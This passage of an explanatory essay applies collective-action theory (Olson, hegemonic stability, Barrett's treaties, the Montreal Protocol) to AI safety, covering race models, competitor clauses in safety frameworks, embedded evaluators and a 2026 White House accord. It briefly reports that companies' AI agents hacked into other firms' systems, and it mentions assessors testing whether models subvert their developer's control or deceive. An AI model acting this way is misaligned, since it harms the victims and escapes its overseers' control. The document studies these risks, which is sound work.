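The more owners there are, the more likely at least one will refuse an agreement, as in Detemple and Kosfeld's votes on binding commitments. A firm that refuses may also profit from the others' agreement by pumping oil they leave in the ground.

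Firms can try a simpler deal, known as prorationing, in which they keep their own wells but limit how much each one pumps. Libecap and Wiggins studied this approach in *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool* (1984). The firms still have to agree on the limits, and any firm can cheat. In the early 1930s, after the discovery of a huge field in East Texas, the large oil companies could not get the small ones to cut production, so they asked the government for help. The Texas Railroad Commission then set compulsory quotas, which favoured the small producers.

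## Can one or a few great powers supply what all states need?

The oil companies in East Texas could ask a government to impose quotas, but states have no government above them. If states want open trade, a strong alliance or an intact ozone layer, they have to agree among themselves, or one of them has to provide it for the rest. A very powerful state might provide the good alone because it gains enough from it to make that worthwhile, as the largest member does in Olson's privileged groups.

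### A single stabiliser

According to hegemonic stability theory, the world economy stays open and stable only if there is a hegemon, a state powerful enough to supply or enforce an international order largely alone. Eichengreen (1996), in *Hegemonic Stability Theory and Economic Analysis*, calls the economic historian Charles Kindleberger the father of the theory. Kindleberger argued in 1973 that the Depression was so long and deep because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States would not. The blog *IR Folks from Times Past* (2012) quotes the passage, which names three services that a leading state should have supplied:

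- keeping its market fairly open to goods that other countries are desperate to sell
- making long-term loans abroad, especially when business is bad
- lending in a financial crisis, when nobody else will

A longer list in MDWiki's *Charles P. Kindleberger* adds keeping exchange rates fairly stable and coordinating countries' economic policies.

Stopping a bank panic in one country also protects banks elsewhere, including in countries that contributed nothing. Suppose this costs 30 and is worth 100 to the world, like the road repair in the earlier example. A leading state that gets 40 of the benefit will pay the full cost, and the others will gain 60 without paying. This is the benevolent version of the theory. In the coercive version, the leader makes the others pay. *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness* traces the distinction to the political scientist Duncan Snidal.

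| Leader's benefit | Payment from the others | Leader's net gain | Others' net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| 40 | 25 | 35 | 35 |
| 40 | 70 | 80 | −10 |
| 20 | 0 | −10 | 80 |
| 20 | 25 | 15 | 55 |

Coercion can leave everyone better off, and in the last row it makes possible a service that the leader would not have paid for alone. But a state strong enough to collect 25 may be able to collect 70. If it does, then contrary to Olson's expectation, the small no longer exploit the great, and the other states would be better off without the service.

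### Who pays for an alliance?

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, applied Olson's reasoning to NATO. An army that deters an attack on one ally often protects the others too. Once NATO could defend France and Germany, for example, defending Belgium cost almost nothing extra. They therefore expected larger members to spend a larger share of their income on defence. In the earlier example of two people with 35 and 25 to spend, the richer one likewise gave a larger share of their wealth, 43% compared with 20%.

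In 1964, the United States had 60% of the combined income of 14 NATO members but accounted for 71% of their military spending. It spent 9% of its income on defence, compared with 5.5% for West Germany and 1.7% for Luxembourg. Across all 14, national income and the share of it spent on defence had a statistically significant rank correlation of 0.49.

The main exception was Portugal, which had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7%. Portugal was fighting an independence movement in Angola, which had little to do with NATO. Without Portugal, the correlation rises to 0.73, but leaving out an exception after seeing the results is not a fair test. Some American spending also served purposes outside Europe, so the figures probably overstate how much the United States was paying to protect its allies.

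Olson and Zeckhauser expected the pattern to disappear in a major war, when countries want all the defence they can get. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American forces grew. They also noted that armies bring purely national benefits, which give small members a reason to pay. Allies who distrust each other may therefore have larger forces than friendly allies, but will coordinate them less well.

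Benefits specific to each country probably became more important later. Nuclear deterrence can protect every member at once, but troops guarding one border can't also guard another. After NATO adopted a strategy in 1967 that relied more on conventional forces, the link between a member's size and its defense burden weakened.

By 2025, some smaller NATO members were spending a larger share of national income on defence than the United States. NATO estimated the share at about 4.5% for Poland, 4.0% for Lithuania, 3.7% for Latvia, 3.4% for Estonia and 3.2% for the United States. The first four all border Russia, but danger alone doesn't explain their spending if defence is a pure public good, because Estonia could still rely on the much larger American forces. Its spending makes more sense if Estonia doubts that those forces would come, or wants troops that will defend Estonia in particular.

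At a summit in The Hague in June 2025, NATO members agreed to spend 5% of national income on defence and related needs by 2035, including 3.5% on core military spending. Spain said it could meet its obligations with less. If everyone else reached the target, large and small members would spend similar shares of their income on these needs. But these are promises for 2035. In January 2026, President Trump called for a $1.5 trillion American military budget for 2027, about 50% more than the existing one.

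Trump had also questioned whether the United States would defend allies that spent too little. Olson and Zeckhauser thought such threats would be weak, because the United States would suffer too if an ally fell to a common enemy. If allies now believe the threat, they can no longer count on protection without paying, so they have less reason to free-ride.

### Can a few states replace a hegemon?

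Snidal argued in 1985 that a hegemon's decline need not end cooperation, because a few powerful states can take its place. A k-group is the smallest set of members who would gain from providing a good together, even if everyone else free-rode.

Suppose there are 20 states, that a state gives up 10 by acting, and that each state that acts provides every state, including itself, with a benefit of 3. A state acting alone loses 7. Three states acting together get 9 each, so they each lose 1. Four get 12 each and come out 2 ahead, so the k-group has four members. The other 16 also get 12 each but give up nothing.

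A few states may even do better than a hegemon. In the earlier street-lamp example, the delivery business bought only four lamps because it considered only its own 40% of the benefit. Three residents who together got 70% of the benefit and agreed to act as one would buy seven, raising the surplus for the whole street from 320 to 455. Unlike the delivery business, though, they would first have to agree on how to split the bill.

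*From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* suggests the Group of Seven (G7) as a real example of such a group and argues that it became the world economy's stabiliser. The G7 brings together the leaders, finance ministers and central bank governors of seven rich countries.

Institutions built by a hegemon may also survive its decline. Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that cooperation need not then collapse, because international institutions help states learn what others are doing and reach agreements more easily, and because maintaining an institution is easier than creating one. Suppose an institution costs 100 to set up and 5 a year to run. A hegemon that gains 15 a year from it, with a discount factor of 0.95, would value its net gain of 10 a year at 200, so it would build the institution. If the hegemon declines and gains only 6 a year, it would no longer build the institution,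 but it would keep an existing one running because the gain still exceeds the running cost.

Critics also doubted that the theory suited free trade, its main application. Gowa's *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* (1989) lists three assumptions they challenged: that a hegemon prefers free trade, that free trade is a public good, and that only a privileged group can supply it. A country that buys much of the world's coffee can push down the price by taxing imports, so a hegemon might prefer a tariff. A hegemon can also refuse to lower its tariffs for countries that don't lower theirs, which makes access to its market unlike a public good.

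### How can anyone test a theory with two main cases?

The theory grew out of two cases, Britain in the late nineteenth century and the United States in the mid-twentieth, so they can't also serve as an independent test of it. Krasner's (1976) *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* applied the theory to six periods, but consecutive periods in one world economy are not independent cases in the way that six separate villages might be. A war or a new technology can change both the balance of power and the amount of trade.

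Researchers disagree about which states were hegemons. Keohane (1982), in *The Demand for International Regimes*, noted that new research was questioning whether Britain had ever been one in a meaningful sense. The 1930s raise a different problem, because the United States was already the largest economy but, according to Kindleberger, was unwilling to lead. He may be right, but if "unwilling" just means that a powerful state didn't lead, no failure could count against the theory. A fair test would need evidence of what the state stood to gain, gathered separately from evidence of what it did.

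Cohen (2008), in *International Political Economy*, says the theory dominated American research in the field for two decades and then faded into obscurity. Alliances and environmental treaties are more useful evidence for its underlying logic, because there are more of them and researchers can sometimes estimate what each state had to gain.

### Why treaties stay small when the stakes are high

If only a k-group of four acts, states miss most of the possible gains. If all 20 states in the example acted, each would get 60 for a cost of 10. Barrett (1998) explains in *A Theory of International Cooperation* why a treaty may still get only four signatures.

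If one of four signatories leaves, the other three would lose by continuing, so they stop. The one that left then gets nothing instead of 2, so each of the four has a reason to stay. If one of five leaves, the other four carry on, and the one that left gets 12 for free instead of the 5 it had as a member. A fifth member therefore won't stay. In general, the number of signatories is the smallest whole number above the cost of acting divided by the benefit that each participant gives every state. Here that is 4, the first whole number above 10/3.

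The table keeps the cost at 10 and the number of states at 20.

| Benefit to every state from each participant | Signatories | Total net gain with that treaty | Total net gain if all 20 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 120 | 240 |
| 3 | 4 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 2 | 220 | 2,200 |

All states sign a treaty when they have almost nothing to gain from cooperating. As the stakes rise, a smaller group finds it worthwhile to keep cooperating without the others, so it can no longer credibly threaten to stop if they leave. The treaty then achieves more in total, but a smaller share of what is possible.

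Patience doesn't solve this problem, although it can sustain cooperation in the repeated games described earlier. Those games assume that players will carry out a punishment even if it hurts them, but diplomats can meet and call it off. Suppose a state cheats for a year, and the others respond by doing nothing for a year while the cheat makes amends by acting alone. In a group of four, each punisher gets 3 that year, which is more than the 2 it would get if they all forgave the cheat and resumed cooperation at once. In a group of five, each would still get 3 from punishing but 5 from forgiving, so the threat to punish isn't credible.

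This fits the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty, which involved only four countries and which FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* describes as a success. But Barrett assumes that all states are identical and can punish a free-rider only by ceasing to provide the good, and neither assumption held for the most successful environmental treaty.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. Nearly every country joined, and emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals have fallen by more than 95%. Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), attributes much of this success to how much the United States stood to gain. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) produced these estimates at the time, in billions of 1985 dollars:

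| Effect on the United States | All parties carry out the treaty | The United States carries it out alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,352 |

Most of the benefit came from preventing deaths from skin cancer. White House economists reached a similar conclusion. Moore (1987), in *Ozone Background Paper*, estimated that a freeze and a 20% cut would cost at most $13 billion and bring benefits worth roughly 100 times their cost.

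Such estimates depend on how people will behave over more than a century and on how to value their lives. The EPA expected more than five million American skin cancer deaths by 2165 without controls. It later estimated that the fully implemented treaty would prevent about 2.3 million such deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. The two figures cover different periods and different controls, but the case for acting alone would have held even if the EPA had overstated the benefits by a factor of 60.

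The United States was therefore close to being a privileged group of one, and it had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. But it could not have saved the ozone layer alone. Without any controls, the EPA expected the layer to shrink by 15.7% by 2050 and 50% by 2100. American action alone would have reduced those losses only to 10.4% and 49%, because other countries' emissions were going to grow. With the treaty, the loss in 2100 would be 1.2%.

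The United States therefore had a strong interest in getting other countries to join. It proposed a 95% cut, while the European Community wanted only a freeze, and they settled on 50%. American companies such as DuPont came to support international controls, probably in part because they expected to sell the substitutes.

Barrett thinks that cooperation on ozone brought only small gains, because every industrial country would have wanted to ban CFCs even if no other country did. That seems hard to reconcile with the EPA's estimate that the United States would gain $2.2 trillion from others' participation. The two views differ partly because Barrett compares the treaty with a world in which each industrial country bans CFCs on its own, while the EPA compared it with one in which only the United States does. But Europe's reluctance suggests that its governments, at least, did not yet see a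 ban as worthwhile.

### How trade measures changed the incentives

The treaty banned its parties from trading in CFCs, or in products containing them, with countries that had not joined. Such a ban can change a state's choice. In the earlier example of 20 states, each can pay 10 to give every state 3, so a state saves 7 by staying out, however many others take part. If each party's trade is worth 0.5 to an outsider, an outsider facing a trade ban by four parties loses only 2 and stays out. With 15 parties it would lose 7.5, so it joins, as do the other outsiders.

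Joining has become a coordination problem, in which each state wants to join if enough others do. A great power's size helps because other countries want access to its market. If one party's trade is worth 5 to an outsider instead of 0.5, the treaty needs only five ordinary members besides that party before the rest want to join.

Trade bans usually hurt the countries that impose them too, so outsiders may not believe the threat. Barrett (1999) argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that they believed the ozone treaty's threat mainly because of leakage. If CFC factories could move to countries outside the treaty, the parties would lose the business without protecting the ozone layer, so they had good reason to enforce the ban. When Russia later threatened not to comply, the other parties hinted at trade restrictions, and this was enough to make it back down.

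The treaty also gave poor countries more time to cut their emissions, and from 1990 rich countries paid their extra costs. By 2009, rich countries had contributed more than $2.5 billion, according to Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009). Without these payments, the trade ban could have forced poor countries to join a treaty that left them worse off, as in the coercive version of hegemony.

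The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had none of these advantages. Influential studies suggested that the United States would lose from it even if every party complied, and the US refused to ratify. The treaty put no limits on developing countries' emissions and did not threaten non-members with trade restrictions. Such restrictions would also have been harder to design, because making almost any product emits greenhouse gases, and customs officers can't tell how much by inspecting it.

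### Which goods can a great power supply?

A great power is most useful for best-shot goods, where only the largest effort counts. If an asteroid is heading for Earth, one successful mission to deflect it protects every country. A state with the technology may benefit enough to pay for the mission alone, but if several states have it, they might wait for one another or launch duplicate missions.

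Protecting the ozone layer depends on total emissions, so a great power's own efforts matter in proportion to its share of that total. That share can shrink, as it does in the forecasts for 2100.

With weakest-link goods, a great power may achieve nothing by acting alone. A disease that survives in one country can return to all the others, however much the richest country spends at home. Suppose eradicating a disease is worth 60 to a great power and 5 to each of ten poor countries, and that each poor country would have to spend 8. None of them would do so without help. The great power could give each of them slightly more than 3, at a total cost of just over 30, which is well below its benefit of 60.

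But all ten have to agree, and any of them could hold out for more. If nine accept 3.1 each, the great power would pay the tenth up to 32. And if the disease survives in a country whose government can't run a vaccination campaign, money alone may not be enough.

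## What would these theories predict for a few unequal AI developers and states?

A few companies, mainly in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the two countries' governments treat each other as rivals. Some experts fear that such a system could help someone make a biological weapon, or that its makers could lose control of it. Almost everyone would gain if developers prevented these outcomes, so AI safety looks like a public good that a small, very unequal group could supply. But developers and states share several goods, and group size and inequality do not affect them all in the same way.

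### Four shared goods

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues sort safety work by its production function. A breakthrough in proving that an AI system will behave as intended is a best-shot good, while basic safety monitoring is a weakest-link good, because an unsafe system built in one country can harm all the others. The table extends this classification to public trust and restraint in a race.

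| What developers share | Closest type | Effect of more developers | Effect of one very large developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety research | Best-shot | More chances of a breakthrough, but each may wait for the others | Helps, if it publishes |
| Avoiding a catastrophic release | Weakest-link | Harder | Helps little unless it can influence the rest |
| Public trust in AI | Commons | Harder, because more companies can damage it | Gives one company a strong reason to protect it |
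| Restraint in a race | Prisoner's dilemma with many players | Harder | Depends on its lead and on how hostile its rivals are |

Safety research has high jointness of supply, since a published method costs no more when 50 developers use it than when five do. *Position* (2025) proposes making companies release a small version of each leading model, which would increase this jointness. It argues that if safety tools that outsiders develop on the small version also work on large models of the same design, every developer of such models benefits.

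Companies may still do too little of this research, because they pay for it up front and competitors share the results. Some of the research also makes AI systems more capable. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI system. The gain in capability gives a company a private reason to do the research, but also a reason to keep the results secret.

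Good research doesn't prevent AI incidents unless developers use it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents.

A large developer can't prevent a catastrophic release alone. Suppose each developer independently has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe this year. The total risk is about 6% with three developers and 18% with ten. If the largest of the ten eliminated its own risk, the total would fall only to 17%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes in 37 countries that aimed at general AI, though many were probably far from building a dangerous system. Unlike the farmers with the dyke, developers are also tempted to skip safety tests, because they can then release their products sooner.

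A large AI company has more reason than a small one to protect public trust in the industry. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) compares a possible AI disaster to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which damaged the reputation of the whole nuclear industry. If a disaster cost AI companies $100 billion in lost sales, in proportion to their size, a company with 40% of the market would lose $40 billion and one with 5% would lose $5 billion, so the small company has less reason to be careful.

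### Applying Olson's test

Olson's test depends on how much of the benefit a member receives, not how much of the work it could do. There are few leading developers, but a catastrophe would harm billions of people. A company that builds 40% of the most capable systems may therefore receive only a small fraction of the benefit of making them safe.

Suppose such a company is worth $400 billion. A safety measure would cost $2 billion and reduce the chance of a major accident by one percentage point. The accident would cost the world $1 trillion, so the measure is worth $10 billion to the world. The table shows who would gain by paying for it alone.

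| Who decides | Loss if the accident happens | Gain from the measure | Worth paying $2 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company, with no liability | $50 billion in lost business | $0.5 billion | No |
| The same company, liable for all the harm | $400 billion, everything it is worth | $4 billion | Yes |
| A company worth $100 billion, liable for all the harm | $100 billion | $1 billion | No |
| A state that bears a quarter of the harm | $250 billion | $2.5 billion | Yes |
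| A state that bears 5% of the harm | $50 billion | $0.5 billion | No |

Liability gives the large company a reason to pay, but not the smaller one, because a company can't lose more than it has. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, considered a liability of $20 billion, about the most insurers could cover for one firm. Based on mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily have paid it, while many AI startups might have gone bankrupt. But Trout thinks competition distorts companies' decisions at least as much as their limited ability to pay does.

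Competition can encourage some kinds of safety, since a company that stops its chatbot from inventing facts will probably win customers. But a company that makes a rare catastrophe slightly less likely may win none, and may lose some if the work delays its next product. We should therefore expect companies to fix faults that annoy customers more readily than faults that endanger outsiders.

A state with a large population and economy has a bigger stake, and can order companies to take precautions instead of paying for them itself. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that some states could be a privileged group in Olson's sense. If the measure cost $4 billion, two states that each bore a quarter of the harm could form a k-group and split the bill. But a state can't directly control developers abroad, and it may want its own companies to win. If the measure helped a rival catch up, and that cost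 the state in the table another $1 billion, its total cost of $3 billion would exceed its gain of $2.5 billion.

### Preparing for an accident

Even developers who try hard to prevent accidents need plans for when prevention fails. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that developers will invest too little in these plans because the benefits are spread widely, while the costs fall on those who have to slow down or keep emergency staff ready. This is Olson's argument, but Mengesha adds that nobody knows how much preparation is enough.

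That uncertainty matters for threshold goods. In the minibus example, suppose the friends have collected 20 and one of them could add 4 more. If the price is 24, that friend should add the 4 as long as the trip is worth more than 4 to them. But if the price is equally likely to be anything from 10 to 40, adding 4 raises the chance of getting a minibus by only 13 percentage points, so the trip has to be worth more than 30 to them. Mengesha cites climate experiments in which cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the threshold was.

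Mengesha proposes a registry where companies, governments and others would say in advance what they would do in particular emergencies. This could reduce doubts about how others will respond. It would do less to prevent free-riding, since a company can file a plan without paying for the staff to carry it out.

### Why companies might rush

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) were early to describe AI safety as a collective action problem between companies. Each company might prefer that everyone take time to make their systems safe, but still rush if it expects its rivals to rush. All three worked at OpenAI, one of the competing companies.

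Suppose two companies earn 10 each if both are careful and 4 each if both rush. If only one rushes, it earns 12 and the careful one earns 2. Each company then earns more by rushing, whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose that customers avoid a company that rushes when they can buy from a careful one, so that a company that rushes alone earns 9 instead of 12. Being careful is now better if the other company is more than two-thirds likely to be careful. With five rivals, if one company rushing is enough to spoil the arrangement, each rival has to be at least 92% likely to be careful. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemmas, strategic uncertainty therefore makes restraint harder as companies are added, even when all of them would prefer it.

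Askell and colleagues list five things that help AI companies cooperate: trust, larger gains when everyone is careful, smaller losses for a company that is careful alone, smaller gains for one that rushes alone, and larger losses when everyone rushes. They expect close competitors to find cooperation harder, because rushing is more likely to change who wins.

Their argument depends on a real advantage to being first. In many industries, later companies do better by copying the leader's research and learning from its mistakes. If that is true of AI, there is less reason to rush.

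### How the number of teams changes the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race that only one team can win. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.4, its AI has a 40% chance of working and a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

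A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When every team knows every other team's skill, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and *e* is 0.5, so the leader chooses 0.4. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below 0.2, and winning that way would be worth slightly less than 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, so the second team has no reason to overtake. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by overtaking. At this value of *e*, a leader with a lead of 0.5 or more can take every precaution and still win.

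The table gives the probability of a disaster when *e* is 0.5, calculated from the model's formulas. A team that drops all its precautions can make up for the largest possible difference in skill when μ is 1, but only a fifth of that difference when μ is 5.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 5 | 5 teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
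| Only its own skill | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everybody's skill | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more risk, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill. Then only less skilled teams cut corners, and a larger field is more likely to have a highly skilled winner. More enmity also raises the risk. With two teams, μ at 1 and everybody's skill known, doubling enmity (*e*) from 0.5 to 1 raises the risk from 42% to 67%.

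Information can be harmful in this model, although it tends to help people who share a canal. Irrigators who see what their neighbours do can reward restraint next season, but the modelled race happens only once. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may have no finish line, in which case companies could respond to one another's behaviour. The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, so it leaves out the danger from several careless developers at once.

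### When a leader provokes the laggard

A clear lead makes the race in Armstrong and colleagues' model safer, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows that a lead can also make a race more dangerous. In its model, two states gradually learn about a technology. At any point, each can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. A more powerful version improves a state's chances of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy the technology safely.

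In a simplified version of the laggard's choice, the laggard expects to lose if it waits. Losing does it a harm of *e*, the level of enmity, while a disaster does it a harm of 1. If it deploys now, it has a 19% chance of winning, an 11% chance of causing a disaster and a 70% chance of losing. The expected harm from deploying is therefore 0.11 + 0.7*e*, which is less than *e* if enmity is above 0.37. If its technology is so poor that it has only a 4% chance of winning, with the same risk of disaster, enmity has to be above 0.73.

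A hostile laggard with fairly good technology may gamble. If it catches up, the risk falls because it can deploy something just as powerful that it understands better. But if the laggard is less hostile or far less capable, it waits, and the race is safer with a gap than with a tie. With three states, either a single leader or a three-way tie can be safest. At intermediate levels of hostility and capability, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either.

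The same model suggests that some safety research could raise the overall risk of disaster. In one example with low enmity, both states avoid the most powerful version they can build when it has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If research lowers that chance to just under 17%, they deploy that version at every stage, and the overall risk rises. Further improvements then reduce the risk. These results describe the safest equilibrium, so real rivals might do worse.

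Experimental evidence supports the idea that laggards are reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. They also responded to their opponent's previous move, as conditional cooperators do. Companies and governments might behave differently from individuals playing a simple game, but the result suggests that a safety agreement has to give the laggard a reason to keep it.

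The leader could offer such a reason by sharing some of its discoveries. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which the laggard, in return, agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. This resembles the bargain between head-enders and tail-enders, because each side has something the other wants. But when the rewards for winning are high, the deal works only for some sizes of gap between leader and laggard.

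The number of players may also be hard to determine. In most of the role-playing exercises in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), states raced each other through their companies. Six companies backed by two hostile governments might behave more like two players than six.

### Predictions to test

The theories disagree most clearly about what happens when a laggard catches up with the leader. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts more risk-taking if the two can see each other's progress, while Stafford and colleagues' model predicts less risk-taking if the two are very hostile to each other and the laggard was already capable.

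| Theory | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Olson's test | Companies pay for safety that protects their own business, and states with a large stake pay for or impose more of the rest | Companies accept large costs that mainly protect outsiders, without pressure from the law |
| Strategic uncertainty | Two or three rivals restrain themselves more easily than six or more | Restraint spreads and lasts among many rivals who can't check on one another |
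| Barrett's treaty model | Agreements that most states join ask little of them | Most states accept costly limits without any penalty for staying out |
| Armstrong and colleagues | The leader takes fewer precautions when its closest rival is known to be near | Precautions stay the same or increase as the rival draws level |
| Stafford and colleagues | A hostile, capable laggard takes more risks than it would after catching up | Such laggards are just as careful before they catch up |
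| Mengesha on preparedness | Companies publish rules for preventing accidents but pay for few joint emergency plans | Competitors voluntarily fund and rehearse joint plans |

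## Have the leading AI companies and states cooperated as predicted?

By December 2026, the leading AI companies had let outsiders inspect some of their work and promised to hire auditors, but had not publicly agreed on any limit to what they build. The United States and China had agreed to even less. This roughly fits the predictions that companies pay mainly for safety that protects their own business, and that agreements that are easy to join require little. But the US government has so much power over these companies that group size and inequality explain only part of what the companies did.

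### Who is at the frontier?

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest publicly available models. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from China and are some months behind. Competition among the three companies is intense, and Felstead (2026) warns in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the incentive to release products quickly may take priority over investment in safety.

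Ranking the companies by spending gives a different order. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent) are among the largest investors in data centres, but of these only Google makes one of the strongest models. Anthropic and OpenAI get much of their computing power from larger companies.

Other companies are powerful because of their position in the supply chain. Felstead also notes that TSMC has a near monopoly on advanced chips and ASML has one on the machines that print them. This gives Taiwan and the Netherlands, where the two companies are based, some influence over every developer. But the US government has more, because the three leading developers are American.

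### Safeguards that depend on rivals

By October 2025, thirteen AI developers had published a safety framework, which lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards the company will use if a model has them. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of them consider how a model's risks compare with those of competitors' models. These companies could weaken their safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones.

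Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its safeguards only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments. A 2024 revision extended this to any case where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, though Anthropic would then press for US regulation. In 2025, OpenAI added a similar clause that applies only if it announces the change, the overall risk of severe harm does not rise meaningfully, and its safeguards stay stronger than the competitor's.

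Both companies argue that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if people can get the same dangerous help from another. Williams and colleagues reply that some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of users, so a second careless company makes things worse. People can also combine two models to do things neither could do alone.

Companies may also misjudge each other, because they can't see all of a competitor's safeguards. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of wrongly judging any given rival less careful than itself. The chance of at least one such mistake is 19% with two rivals and 41% with five, so these clauses make restraint more fragile as the group grows.

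If every company followed OpenAI's conditions and judged its rivals correctly, nobody would be the first to cut safeguards, because the least careful company could not cite a less careful rival. But one mistake, or one developer without such a policy, could start a decline in safeguards. Williams and colleagues studied what the policies allow, not how companies have used them, and companies often revise their policies. Still, the clauses support Askell and colleagues' view that a company's caution depends on what it expects from its rivals.

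### Access for outside assessors

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Until recently, outsiders often tested a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late to catch problems that arise while a company is training a model or using it internally.

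Anthropic later pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research describes how six of its people will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the company's control over them. They can examine only what the agreement covers, but they can tell the public about those limits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

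NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that this access appears much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it.

This looks like conditional cooperation between two close rivals. Anthropic made a promise, and OpenAI matched it but delivered less than promised. The small number of leading developers probably helped, because everyone could see whether OpenAI had responded. But OpenAI may simply have wanted to avoid looking less safe than its rival. By the end of September, both companies had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Both therefore had a commercial reason to reassure the public, and Olson's test predicts this kind of spending.

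### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of several technology companies agreed to a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* lists the accord's four parts: controls that monitor models for dangerous behaviour, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it had no penalties or deadlines.

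Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta drafted the text after a conversation at a state dinner the week before, and that Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped gather support. This is perhaps the clearest case where having few companies involved helped, because one executive could send a draft to most of the companies that mattered and reach agreement within about a week. The accord also didn't need unanimity, unlike the commitments in Detemple and Kosfeld's experiment. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon came to the lunch, but their companies didn't sign, and the others went ahead.

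On 3 December, the White House announced deadlines for six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
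| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

Under the last item, companies "will aim" to hold the meeting, according to the wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

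Each company can do all of this without relying on its rivals, so the accord avoids most of the uncertainty about what others will do that would make a joint slowdown difficult. The accord may also require little of some companies. OpenAI, for example, says its November assessments help meet its commitments under the accord. This is close to Barrett's prediction that agreements with many members require little of them, although his model was about states.

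### The Paris Call

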